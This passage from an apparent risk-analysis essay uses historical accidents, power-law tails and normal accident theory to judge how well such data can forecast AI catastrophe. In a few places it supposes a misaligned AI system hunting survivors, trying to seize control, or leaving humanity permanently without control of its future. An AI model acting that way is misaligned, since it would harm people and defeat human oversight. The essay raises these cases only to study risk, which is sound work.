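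The costs are also uncertain. The 2015 paper puts Three Mile Island at $2.8 billion, while a later University of Sussex statement about the same research puts it at about $10 billion. The 2015 paper also gave a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. The same three researchers changed this period to between 65 and 150 years in an article for Scientists for Global Responsibility, based on a list that had grown to 184 events.

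Arguments like this are common wherever people find power laws. Altmann (2024), in *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems*, concludes that the long-running controversies over such laws come mostly from differences in method and interpretation, and much less from new data. A few more years of accident data therefore probably won't settle the shape of the tail.

### A power law for cyberattacks

Cyber incidents are a closer analogy for AI catastrophes than reactor accidents are, because one software fault or attack can hit thousands of organisations at once. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues studied insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026). They used a language model to group claims that arose from the same incident and found more than 150 incidents with at least two victims. They measured an incident's size by its number of victims, adjusted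 for how many claims they had from each year, because insurance claims don't show the full economic loss.

The tail exponent was 0.74 for the chance of an event of at least a given size. The paper reports 1.74 because it describes the chance of an event of exactly that size, which falls faster as size increases. A test of whether the data could plausibly come from a power law gave a p-value of 0.52, well above the paper's rejection threshold of 0.1.

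Passing this test doesn't rule out other distributions. Henderson and colleagues also tried a lognormal and a power law with a cutoff, in which very large events become much rarer. Both fitted slightly better on average, but the differences were far too small to be conclusive. They kept the pure power law because they wanted a worst case, which is sensible for an insurer but makes the resulting frequencies too pessimistic to use as best estimates.

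They then extrapolated from the largest incident in their data, the 2023 MOVEit data breach. They predicted an event 100 times larger once every 206 years on average, with a standard deviation of 621 years, and an event ten times larger every 28 years. If MOVEit cost $1 billion, a list of past cyber catastrophes has nine events of the latter size between 1998 and 2026, where they predicted about one. Henderson and colleagues reply that most of these losses came before 2005. If they instead use the $1.7 billion loss from the 2024 CrowdStrike outage as the baseline, only one event since 2005 was ten times larger. So the predicted rate of events only ten times larger than any in their data was either roughly right or too low by a factor of nine, depending on the baseline and the period.

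The largest events might be rarer than a power law implies because people respond while a disaster is growing. During the NotPetya attack of 2017, companies that heard about it shut down their computers before the malware reached them.

### Where the curve has to end

A power law has no upper limit, but the damage a reactor or dam can do is limited. A reactor holds a fixed amount of radioactive material, which can reach a limited number of people and buildings. Wheatley and colleagues imagine an accident that makes New York or Zurich uninhabitable and put the loss at up to tens of trillions of dollars. If that estimate is right, the $100 trillion column in the table above describes accidents that probably cannot happen. A dam failure can likewise drown only the people downstream. Extrapolating these curves to a global catastrophe therefore assigns a positive probability to an event that these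 technologies cannot physically cause.

Even for losses within those limits, the average depends on where the limit lies. With an exponent of 0.55 and one event a year, the expected nuclear loss is $1.4 billion a year if nothing worse than Fukushima is possible. It rises to $4 billion if the worst case is ten times as costly, and to $11 billion if it is a hundred times as costly. (The 2015 paper's table appears to list these figures and those for the dragon-king model the wrong way round.)

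War deaths are a useful comparison, because their upper limit is the whole human population. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, analysed 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years. The tail exponent was about 0.67, low enough to imply an infinite average death toll, which is impossible when the world has only so many people. They deal with this by stretching the scale. If H is the world population, L the smallest death toll they include and Y the number of deaths, they replace Y with

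L − H · ln((H − Y) / (H − L))

This barely changes the death tolls of ordinary wars but moves the upper limit to infinity. With H, the world population, at 7.2 billion, the toll of a war that kills 1% of humanity rises from 72 million to 72.4 million, while that of a war that kills 99% rises from 7.1 billion to 33 billion. They fit a heavy-tailed distribution to the stretched numbers and convert the result back. For conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths, scaled to the 2015 population, the recorded average is 17.7 million deaths, and their corrected average, which they call the "shadow mean", is 36.9 million. On this model, the historical average is less than half the true one because the worst possible wars haven't happened yet.

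The correction depends on a part of the curve with no data. By their count, no conflict has killed more than 19% of the world's population, so the record can't show how the tail behaves between 19% and 100%. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), which applies the same method to pandemics, says that when the limit is very high, "no model will be able to see the difference" between a bounded tail and an unbounded one.

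Hanson shows how much this matters for extinction by extending one power law for war deaths in two ways. In the first, a disaster of severity S kills S people, or everybody if S exceeds the population. This gives roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a war that kills everyone. In the second, people differ in how well they can survive, so the last survivors are much harder to kill than the first victims. If T is the population and D the number of deaths, then

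1/D = 1/S + 1/T

A disaster with S equal to the whole population now kills half of it, and one ten times as severe kills 91%. The annual chance of a war that kills everyone drops below 1 in 3 million. If humanity needs at least a hundred survivors in one place to recover, as Hanson assumes, the chance of falling below that number is about 1 in 500,000. Both versions fit the historical record, because it contains no event in which most of humanity died.

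### Larger accidents or a different kind of event

Extrapolation assumes that the process behind the small events also produces the large ones. This is reasonable for a nuclear accident somewhat worse than Fukushima, but much less so for human extinction, since none of the accidents or cyberattacks in these datasets shows a process that could cause it. The dragon-king studies suggest that the process can change even within one technology. If something similar happened with AI, a curve fitted to its ordinary failures could greatly underestimate the chance of catastrophe. The curve could also overestimate that chance if something limits how large AI accidents can get.

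*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes one way such a change could happen. In its mathematical model, a property of an AI system, such as its computing power or autonomy, varies around a critical threshold. Below the threshold the system does no harm, but above it the system jumps into a new state and losses grow rapidly. If the property can go far enough beyond the threshold, the losses have a heavy tail. Perrier doesn't test whether real AI systems have such a threshold, and notes how little data on AI risk exists.

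Hanson's second curve also assumes that people in remote places with large stores of food are more likely to survive a disaster. This is true of ordinary disasters, which don't target survivors, but a misaligned AI system might seek survivors out if it treated them as a threat to its aims. The first curve could then be the better guide.

These curves measure disasters by deaths or dollars lost. AI could cause humanity to permanently lose control of its future while most people stayed alive and the economy kept growing, and an exponent fitted to past losses can't give the probability of that outcome.

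## Early disasters with causes nobody had foreseen

A probabilistic safety assessment (PSA) adds up the frequencies of the accidents that its analysts have thought of. If a new technology often fails in ways they missed, the total will be too low. Accident counts can't show how often failures were unforeseen, because they record that a dam broke but not what its designers had expected. Investigations are more useful, since investigators usually ask what the engineers believed, what they had tested and whether they had good reason to be confident.

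### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers in May 1952. It cruised about twice as high as other airliners, so its cabin had to hold a pressure difference about 50% greater than usual. Every flight stretched the cabin's metal skin and relaxed it again. Metal can crack from *fatigue* when a load it would easily bear once is repeated often enough.

*The Real Story of the Comet Disasters* (Withey, 2019) points out that engineers had known about metal fatigue for a century before the Comet airliners crashed. Railway axles had broken from it in the 1800s. In a Nevil Shute novel, a scientist predicts that metal fatigue will bring down an airliner. Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* reports that the British government's lawyer cited the novel when he opened the Comet inquiry.

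According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), de Havilland and the British regulator thought that a cabin that survived twice its working pressure undamaged would not fail from fatigue in service. The rules required a test at only one and a third times the working pressure, but de Havilland tested to twice. In 1953, after experts had begun to doubt this reasoning, the company also repeatedly applied the working pressure to the front section of a cabin. The skin cracked at a window corner after 18,000 cycles. De Havilland wanted the cabin to last 10,000 flights, and no Comet had yet made more than about 800, so the margin looked ample.

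On 10 January 1954 a Comet that had made 1,290 pressurised flights broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline, BOAC, stopped its Comet services while a committee listed everything that might have gone wrong. The committee thought fire was the most likely cause, and looked for fatigue mainly in the wings. Engineers then modified the aircraft to cover what the regulator's chairman called "every possibility that imagination has suggested", and flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet, which had made only 900 pressurised flights, broke up near Naples and killed 21 people.

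Investigators put a whole Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure to simulate flights. The cabin burst from a window corner after 3,060 real and simulated flights, 1,230 of them in service. Wreckage from the Elba crash showed metal fatigue at the corner of a small window in the roof. De Havilland had calculated an average stress of 28,000 pounds per square inch around the window corners, but the measured peak was about 43,000.

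A formula from 1963, which Withey applies to the Comet, shows why the peak matters so much:

da/dN = A(ΔK)^m

Here a is the length of a crack, N the number of flights, and A and m constants for the metal. ΔK measures how hard each flight pulls at the crack's tip, and it rises in proportion to the stress. Withey estimates m at 5 for the Comet's skin. A crack of a given length would therefore grow almost nine times as fast at 43,000 pounds per square inch as at 28,000. (Withey's calculated life for the Elba aircraft is 1,272 flights, within 2% of the truth. Some of that must be luck, because cabins built to the same drawings can differ in fatigue life by a factor of nine or more.)

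De Havilland's own fatigue test had misled the company because its engineers used a cabin section that they had earlier pumped up to twice the working pressure to prove its strength. According to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, this overload permanently changed the metal at the window corners and made it more resistant to fatigue. The company's section lasted about six times as long as the cabin in the tank, which lasted more than three times as long as the one lost near Naples. Ordinary variation between cabins can account for the difference between the last two.

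The Court of Inquiry into the Comet crashes did not blame de Havilland, whose methods followed the good practice of the time. But the company's chief structural engineer testified that he had known that overloading the test section before its fatigue test might lengthen its life. He had considered the margin large enough anyway, and the court found this reasonable. British rules changed in 1956 to require a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not undergone earlier strength tests. The Comet returned to airline service in 1958 with a new window design.

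By the time of the Naples crash, Comets had flown almost 25,000 hours, or roughly 8,000 flights. Two fatigue failures in 8,000 flights is 250 per million, about a hundred times the fatal accident rate that Airbus gives for first-generation jets around 1980. Anyone relying on the 1953 test would have put the risk of fatigue failure close to zero.

### Windscale

Windscale Pile No. 1, a reactor in north-west England, had a core of graphite and uranium, cooled by air that left through a tall chimney. Neutrons displace atoms in graphite, which then stores energy and can release it suddenly as heat. According to Damn Interesting's *The Windscale Disaster*, the reactor's builders did not understand this. After two years of operation, the core grew unexpectedly hot, once while the reactor was shut down. The operators then began annealing the graphite, which meant heating it from time to time to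 release the stored energy in a controlled way.

By October 1957 the operators had known about the stored energy for years. The fire began during the ninth annealing. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Ninth graphite annealing and the accident of October 10, 1957* describes the procedure as based more on experience than on theory, and adds that the reactor had probably never run so long between shutdowns. On the evening of 7 October the operators turned off the blowers and ran the reactor at low power to warm the graphite. The next morning parts of the core seemed to be cooling too early. At 11:05 the operators started a second heating and let the power rise higher than planned, according to EBSCO's *England's Windscale Reactor Releases Radiation*. Some of the thermometers were not in the hottest places, and by 10 October the core was on fire.

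A committee under the physicist William Penney interviewed 37 people and reported within about two weeks. It attributed the fire to a can of uranium that had burst and oxidised, but a later report contradicted this, and Wikipedia's *Windscale fire* describes the precise cause as unknown. The authorities dealt with the hazard by never restarting either Windscale reactor.

The physicist John Cockcroft prepared for a fire at Windscale without foreseeing what would cause it. During construction, he warned that a fire could ignite the uranium and send radioactive material up the chimney, and he asked for filters. The builders ignored him until the chimneys were standing, then fitted filters at the top, which engineers mocked as "Cockcroft's follies". The American Nuclear Society's *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (2025) credits the filters with preventing a radiological disaster, although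 a good deal of radioactive iodine still escaped. Because the filters worked regardless of what started the fire, a safeguard like this can, unlike a list of known faults, reduce the danger from causes nobody has thought of.

### Malpasset

The Malpasset dam in south-east France was an arch dam, a thin curved concrete wall that transfers the water's thrust to the rock on either side. Builders finished it in 1954, but delays in filling the reservoir kept it from bearing its full load for another five years. On 2 December 1959, after a flash flood, it suddenly collapsed. The water swept down the valley to the sea and killed more than 400 people.

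Investigators attributed the Malpasset dam's failure to *uplift*, the pressure of water that has seeped into the rock beneath a dam. According to UNDRR's summary of their findings, this pressure moved a wedge of rock between a fault and a second break, removing the arch's support. Engineers already allowed for uplift under thick, heavy dams but generally thought it unimportant for thin arches. After Malpasset, they began routinely draining the rock around arch dams.

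The same investigations found that the builders had surveyed the rock poorly and managed the construction badly. A better survey might well have found the faults, even if nobody yet understood what water would do inside them. Malpasset is therefore only partly a case of an unforeseen mechanism.

### Aloha 243 and the epistemic accident

John Downer calls failures like the Comet's *epistemic accidents*. In such an accident, a technical belief turns out to be false although engineers had good reasons to hold it. The term comes from his *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), where the main example is an aircraft type that had been flying for two decades.

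In April 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 was at 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands when an 18-foot section of its roof tore off. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the plane. Boeing had designed the fuselage to prevent this. Metal straps divided the skin into ten-inch-square panels, and a crack was supposed to turn when it reached a strap, so that one panel would flap open and let the air out gently. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long. Because Boeing expected a broken engine blade to make the worst hole, it had dropped 15-inch blades through a pressurised section, and the straps held. It had also pressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the intended life, without a major crack.

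The test fuselage was new and dry, and its metal sheets were properly glued together. The Aloha aircraft was nineteen years old, had imperfect glue, and made many short flights in salty air. Salt water got between the sheets and corroded them, which strained the rivets. Tiny cracks formed at many neighbouring rivet holes, then joined into a single crack too long for the straps to stop. Engineers knew about the tiny cracks, but believed that none could grow from invisible to 40 inches between two inspections. Afterwards airlines paid more attention to how cracks grow when maintaining old aircraft.

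Downer expects epistemic accidents to be more common in innovative designs, which is worrying for AI, and to recur until someone finds the cause. The Comet fits both expectations. Such accidents happen because every test leaves something out. Engineers must judge what they can safely leave out, and some reasonable judgments will be wrong. Downer argues that this holds even if Aloha is a bad example, which seems right. But this argument shows only that such accidents happen, and a forecaster needs to know how often. Downer grants that organisational errors cause many accidents, perhaps most.

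Aloha may be a doubtful example. The American investigators blamed the airline's maintenance. Downer replies that accident reports in the United States conventionally apportion blame, and that Aloha's practice was probably not unusual. Still, the industry had long known that some early 737s had flaws that caused their skin to crack. Whether it should have worried more is a matter of judgment, and Downer gives no rule for distinguishing blameless surprises from negligent ones. A company that wants to avoid blame would also have an incentive to call its accident epistemic.

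### How often the cause is really unknown

All four accidents surprised capable engineers, but none of them involved a phenomenon that was still unknown to engineers when it happened.

| Accident | What engineers already knew | What they misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| Comet, 1954 | Repeated loads crack metal | The stress at window corners, and the value of a test on an overloaded cabin |
| Windscale, 1957 | Irradiated graphite stores energy | How the core would heat up during annealing |
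| Malpasset, 1959 | Water pressure can lift a dam | Its effect on the rock beside a thin arch |
| Aloha 243, 1988 | Small cracks form at rivet holes | How quickly many small cracks could become one |

Many other disasters came from hazards that someone had pointed out. Decades before the tsunami, researchers had documented waves high enough to flood Fukushima, and Chen Xing had objected to the way officials stored water in Henan before the Banqiao dam failed. *Past successful dam performance does not guarantee future successful performance*, an article on lessons from dam failures, describes a case in which knowledge of a hazard was lost. Ice breaking up on the Niobrara River had breached the Spencer dam in Nebraska in 1935 and damaged it badly in 1960 and 1966. The owner's records were destroyed in 1966 and the staff changed, so when ice helped to destroy the dam in 2019, neither the owner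 nor the regulator knew much about the danger.

The famous cases are also a selected sample, because writers and teachers like surprises. Suppose a technology has 200 early accidents, and 20 of them involve a mechanism its engineers had missed. If half of those 20 become famous, but only one in twenty of the other 180, then 10 of the 19 famous accidents will be surprises, compared with only a tenth of all the accidents.

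A fair test of how often early disasters had unforeseen causes would take all of a technology's early accidents, including the unremarkable ones, and check what its engineers had believed beforehand. The usual statistics instead sort accidents by what went wrong. Airbus attributes only 5% of accidents to the failure of a system or component, so new mechanisms of that kind can explain few accidents in today's airliners, but this is not evidence about the 1950s. Undersized spillways caused nearly half of recent dam failures, which suggests that designers knew about the danger but underestimated it.

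The claim that unknown mechanisms cause most early disasters therefore has little support. Misjudging a known mechanism seems to be a more common cause, even among disasters famous for being surprising. But both mistakes can have the same effect on a forecast. An analyst who knew about metal fatigue but trusted de Havilland's test would have left fatigue out of the estimate, as would one who had never heard of it.

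### What to add to an estimate

The true accident rate is the rate from the causes an analyst has included plus the rate from those the analyst has missed. If the included causes produce one accident in 10,000 years and the missed ones produce one in 2,000, the true rate is about one in 1,700 years, six times the analyst's estimate.

If engineers then made the included causes ten times rarer, the estimate would fall to one in 100,000 years, but the true rate would fall only slightly, to about one in 2,000, which is 51 times the estimate. No fixed factor can therefore correct such figures. The proportional error tends to be largest for the systems with the lowest estimated accident rates. It makes more sense to add an allowance for missed causes than to multiply the estimate by ten.

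Past cases give only a rough idea of how much to allow for unforeseen causes. Early probabilistic safety assessments underestimated the frequency of core melts by a factor of about four, even on the lowest count of accidents, and of nuclear losses above $1 billion by a factor of about a hundred. The Comets that crashed had made between a fourteenth and a twentieth as many flights as the test section survived. Some of these gaps come from bad data or from errors about causes that analysts did include. The cases are also a biased sample, because people rarely write about estimates that turned out to be right.

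Operating experience, unlike calculation, can account for causes nobody has imagined. If a fleet makes n flights without an accident, the 3/n bound on the accident rate covers every cause, but only under the conditions those flights have met. Thousands of flights by new Comets gave almost no evidence about whether a cabin would survive its thousandth flight. The spillway of the Oroville dam in California had carried larger flows for years before its concrete broke up in 2017, because leaks and weak rock beneath it had not yet combined to cause a failure. Similarly, an AI model's good behavior in millions of conversations is little evidence of what it would do with far more autonomy.

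For AI, an estimate based on known failure modes could also be too high. Nobody has measured how often a capable AI system with a wrong aim would try to take control, or succeed, the way engineers can measure how often a diesel generator fails to start. If an analyst's guess at the probability of such a takeover is ten times too high, the error could exceed the combined probability of all the causes the analyst missed. Missed causes are a reason to raise an estimate only when the probabilities of the known causes are roughly right.

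## Normal accident theory and its tests

Knowing which technologies are most prone to accidents from unforeseen causes would make it easier to decide how much to allow for them. The American sociologist Charles Perrow thought a technology's proneness to such accidents depends on how its parts fit together. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will eventually have accidents their designers did not foresee, however well people run them. If he was right, we could partly judge how dangerous a new technology such as AI is before it has an accident record.

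### Complexity and coupling

Every part of a system can fail, including its design, equipment, procedures and operators, so designers add backups and alarms. But sometimes two or more small failures interact in a way nobody planned for, defeat the safeguards and confuse the operators. Perrow calls this a *system accident*, or normal accident. In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry, Perrow explains that "normal" means the possibility is built into the system. Such accidents may be very rare.

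Systems with *interactive complexity* have parts that can affect one another in hidden or unplanned ways. They tend to have feedback loops, shared supplies, and gauges that show operators the system's state only indirectly. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is one example. An assembly line is *linear*, because a breakdown in the middle won't interact unexpectedly with one near the end. If each of 100 parts in a line affects only the next, engineers have 99 connections to check. If any part can affect any other, they have 4,950 pairs to check and nearly 4 million sets of four.

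*Tight coupling* means that there is little slack. The steps follow a fixed order, nobody can delay them, and substitutes are scarce, so a failure spreads before anyone can work out what is wrong. Perrow places technologies on a chart by both properties:

| | Linear | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing | Universities, research firms |

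Perrow expects system accidents in technologies that are both complex and tightly coupled. A dam is only tightly coupled, because its failure is easy to understand but often impossible to stop. A university is complex, but it can find another teacher or reverse a bad decision. Backups are a doubtful remedy for system accidents, because each one adds another part that can fail or interact with the rest.

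Perrow also doubts that an organisation can give such systems both the central control and the local discretion they need. They need central control because tight coupling leaves no time for discussion, and local discretion because they are so complex that only the operators on the spot can make sense of an odd combination of faults. He concludes that society should abandon, shrink or thoroughly redesign the systems that could kill hundreds of people at once.

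### Four failures at Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, but its fuel still needed cooling. Emergency pumps started, but workers had left the valves in their pipes closed after maintenance. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened to release it but then stuck open. A recently installed light in the control room seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close.

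Cooling water escaped through the open valve for more than two hours. Steam bubbles formed in the reactor and pushed water toward a gauge, which made the system look too full. The operators had learned in training never to overfill it, so they cut back the emergency water supply. By Perrow's account, more than half of the core melted, and all of it might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not realised what was wrong.

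Perrow counts four failures and says three had happened before. Operators could easily have dealt with any of the four alone. *Managing Nuclear Reactor Accidents*, a report on the accident, discusses human error, mechanical failure and design errors under separate headings, while Perrow thinks the combination of failures caused the accident.

But a very similar accident had begun eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. There too, the relief valve stuck open and the operators cut back the emergency water. *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, credits the operator Mike Derivan with recognising the problem in time. The reactor was running at low power, which left more room for error. An engineer at the company that built both reactors then warned colleagues that operators elsewhere might make the same mistake,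 but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, prefers to explain the accident by management failures. That seems at least half right. Although the exact combination of four faults may have been new, the misunderstanding that caused most of the damage had occurred before, and the reactor's manufacturer could have prevented it by passing on its own engineers' warnings.

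### A ranking without a rate

Perrow's chart ranks technologies but gives no accident probabilities. To calculate one, an analyst would have to know how many combinations of failures are dangerous and how often each occurs, and by Perrow's definition, nobody knows this about a complex system.

The theory also covers fewer disasters than people often assume. Perrow thinks that ordinary component failures cause the vast majority of accidents, and that these are preventable. He attributes Bhopal, Chernobyl, the loss of the Challenger space shuttle and the Exxon Valdez oil spill to large, avoidable mistakes, so none of them counts as a system accident. If system accidents are the only unavoidable ones, the theory is little help in estimating how often a technology causes disasters overall.

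Perrow adds that catastrophes are rare because so much has to go wrong together. For a gas leak to become a catastrophe, a large amount has to escape, the wind has to carry it toward people, and those people must have no warning. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years that could have been as deadly, but the other conditions were missing each time. Seventeen releases without a catastrophe provide limited reassurance, because the 95% upper bound on the chance that such a release becomes another Bhopal is still 16%.

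In the same entry, written around 2001, Perrow predicted that growth in air travel "guarantees catastrophic accidents on a monthly basis" and that accidents at chemical and nuclear plants "seem bound to increase". Airlines have done far better, with about three fatal jet accidents a year over the last decade by Boeing's count. The only reactor cores to melt since 2001 are the three at Fukushima. Data on chemical plants are too poor to settle that part of the forecast.

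Perrow gives a reason such forecasts might fail. He thinks almost all systems that began complex and tightly coupled have since become simpler or looser. Jet engines are less complex than the piston engines they replaced, and air traffic controllers loosened their system by keeping aircraft in separate lanes. A technology's position on the chart can therefore change over its lifetime, much as its accident rate does. Perrow was also reassured by the year 2000, when many computers failed to handle the new date but their failures stayed isolated.

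### Organisations that rarely fail

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick instead studied organisations that do dangerous work for years with hardly any disasters, which they called *high reliability organisations*. Their examples included American air traffic control and the crews of two aircraft carriers. Weick and his colleagues later listed five habits these organisations share: they worry constantly about failure, distrust simple explanations, watch daily operations closely, prepare to recover from errors, and defer to people with experience. The researchers proposed that members' strong shared safety culture resolves Perrow's dilemma, because leaders can let front-line workers make decisions without losing control of the organisation's goals.

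The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Roberts suggested counting how often an organisation could have failed catastrophically but did not, and calling it highly reliable if the count is in the tens of thousands. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that almost any organisation would pass. If a disaster is possible every second, there are 86,400 opportunities a day, so an organisation with one disaster every day would still qualify. They recommend using accident rates instead, and note that the rate for aircraft carrier landings is fairly high.

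They also doubt that the examples contradict Perrow. Controllers keep aircraft well apart, so there is usually time to correct a mistake. Researchers observed the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather. La Porte and a colleague wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". If so, their systems are not complex in Perrow's sense, and their success doesn't show that good habits can make a complex system safe.

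In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared how well the two theories explained accidents and near misses in a much harder case, the handling of American nuclear weapons. In one near miss, during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and raised a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway.

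Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better. Military units often failed to learn from such events because people had careers and reputations to protect, and some safety devices created new dangers. But *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) points out that the same near misses can serve as evidence for either side. They can be read as showing how close the world came to disaster or how well the defences held. No nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, but even 60 years without an accidental detonation rule out only a rate above about 5% a year.

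### Testing the theory on refineries

Researchers have rarely tested Perrow's theory with data. Frederick Wolf tested it on American oil refineries, and Perrow cites his work as support. *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (Sammarco, 2005) reports that Wolf described each refinery as a network of processing units, the pipes between them, and the points where they join. From this Wolf calculated an index of complexity, meant to reflect how many states the refinery could be in. Complex and tightly coupled refineries had more fires, explosions and accidental releases of hazardous material.

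Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, studied 70 refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found that a refinery's available resources were related to how often it had accidental releases (p = 0.01). Wolf suggests that tight budgets can create tight coupling, presumably because they leave a plant with less slack. On this view, managers partly choose how tightly coupled a plant is, which brings the theory closer to Hopkins' explanation of Three Mile Island.

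These results fit Perrow's theory, but they also fit a simpler one. A refinery with more pipes and joints has more places to leak, so it could have more releases even if no two failures interacted. Most releases are presumably the component failures that Perrow distinguishes from system accidents. A better test would compare refineries that have the same number of parts but connect them differently, or count only accidents in which several failures combined.

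Sammarco tried to measure complexity directly. Thirty-two volunteers used a simple and a more complex version of a simulated control system for office lighting. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median predictability rating was about 2.5 for the complex version and between 4.4 and 5 for the simple one. Five of fifteen measures of the system's structure were correlated with the volunteers' ratings. The experiment shows that researchers can measure at least part of what Perrow meant by complexity, but it collected users' impressions rather than data on accidents.

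### Objections from Hopkins and Leveson

Hopkins' broader critique, *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that the theory applies to very few accidents, defines its terms poorly, and is of little use for policy. Perrow would agree that system accidents are rare but answer that they still matter if they can kill thousands. The objection about definitions is harder to answer, because Perrow admits in a footnote, quoted by Leveson and colleagues, that he may have placed some technologies on the chart partly based on their accident records. To the extent that he did, the chart repeats the accident counts, and combining the two in a prior counts the same evidence twice.

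In *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, Silvast and Kelman (2013) doubt that any accident record could refute the theory. An accident-free past doesn't rule out a future accident, and an analyst can often redraw a system's boundary so that an event does or doesn't count as a normal accident. They still want engineers to learn the theory, because societies keep building systems as if it were false. But a claim that an accident is inevitable means little without a time scale. If a plant averages one system accident per 10,000 years and runs for 40 years, its chance of ever having one is about 0.4%.

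Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, and her colleagues accept that complexity and coupling make accidents more likely. But they deny that a whole industry belongs in one place on Perrow's chart, since engineers can design two reactors or two spacecraft very differently. They also point out that aircraft have very few accidents despite sitting in the most dangerous part of the chart, and that refineries and chemical plants have many even though manufacturing sits in the safest part. The aircraft example is a good one, but the manufacturing example is less fair because Perrow lists chemical plants separately, among the complex and tightly coupled systems.

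Dulac and colleagues think Perrow is too pessimistic because he considers only one way to improve safety, adding backups. Engineers can also, they say, replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, simplify the design, or loosen the coupling. But Perrow does recommend simpler, more loosely coupled designs, so the two sides are closer than their language suggests. They differ mainly on how often such redesigns are possible and affordable.

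### Where AI belongs on the chart

Three papers apply the theory to AI in different ways: *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’* (Maas, 2018), *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021), and *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023).

| Paper | Complexity | Coupling | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maas | High | Tight in many uses | Nobody can fully predict the software, and it acts too fast for people to stop it |
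| Williams and Yampolskiy | Varies | Varies | Each system needs its own score, for each thing it controls |
| Bianchi and colleagues | High | Loose now, tight in future | Models are opaque, but few yet feed directly into other models |

The disagreement about coupling comes largely from the choice of examples. Maas is thinking of trading programs, cyber operations and weapons, where rivals compete on speed. He makes an exception for uses where people act slowly on a program's advice, such as court sentencing. Bianchi and colleagues wrote before AI agents were widely used. Agents pass their output straight to other programs and models, so by their paper's own standard AI has since moved toward tight coupling. Developers partly control how far it moves. The paper suggests asking a person to confirm each important action, which would loosen the coupling but slow the system down.

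The case for high complexity is stronger. Operators have only a limited understanding of how a model reaches its output, which matches Perrow's description of complexity. Maas adds that people may not recognise a near miss in such a system. AI companies could then lack the small warnings from which airlines have learned so much. Bianchi and colleagues also mention the 175 billion parameters of the language model GPT-3, but this is weak evidence of interacting failures because a parameter is not a part that breaks on its own.

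Both papers apply Perrow's theory to an accident that he does not count as a system accident. Bianchi and colleagues write that Chernobyl unfolded much as Perrow had outlined, and Maas lists the loss of Challenger among the accidents the theory has helped explain.

Williams and Yampolskiy rate each AI system separately, scoring coupling and complexity on three levels and reading the risk of a system accident from a table. A robot vacuum cleaner gets a medium score for its movements, because small changes in a room can greatly alter its path, and a low score for the state of the floor. They put the worst damage it could do at about $200, but they report in a footnote that a similar robot got tangled in the hair of someone asleep on the floor, who needed paramedics. The scores may help a company decide which systems to examine first, but they are rough judgments that nobody has checked against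 accident rates.

Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, applies the rival theory to AI, arguing that in high-risk uses the people and the AI together must work as a high reliability organisation. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) raises the hope that researchers could someday turn such theories into quantitative principles for overseeing powerful AI. But the organisations in La Porte's examples had near-complete technical knowledge. Developers of large neural networks have nothing like it, so copying the habits of an aircraft carrier's crew may not give them the same results.

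Leveson's approach requires less knowledge. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies it to AI. Engineers define the harms they want to prevent, look for system states that could lead to them, and then redesign the system or add controls that return it to normal. They don't need to foresee every cause. Dulac and colleagues point out that a ship can carry lifeboats even if nobody has listed all the ways it might sink. For AI, this works only if people can recognise a dangerous state in time and the controls still function once the system is in it.

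## Accidents caused by control software

Software doesn't wear out as pipes and valves do. Its faults are usually there from the start, and every copy has the same ones. A fault does harm only when particular circumstances trigger it, which may take years.

A program's accident rate depends more on how people use it than on how old it is. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes a school in Chicago that trained students on a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-20. The machine blew fuses as often as three times a week when a new class began, then ran for months without trouble. The physicist Frank Borger traced the blown fuses to a software fault that certain unusual ways of editing the treatment settings could trigger. A failure rate measured during a quiet month would have been zero.

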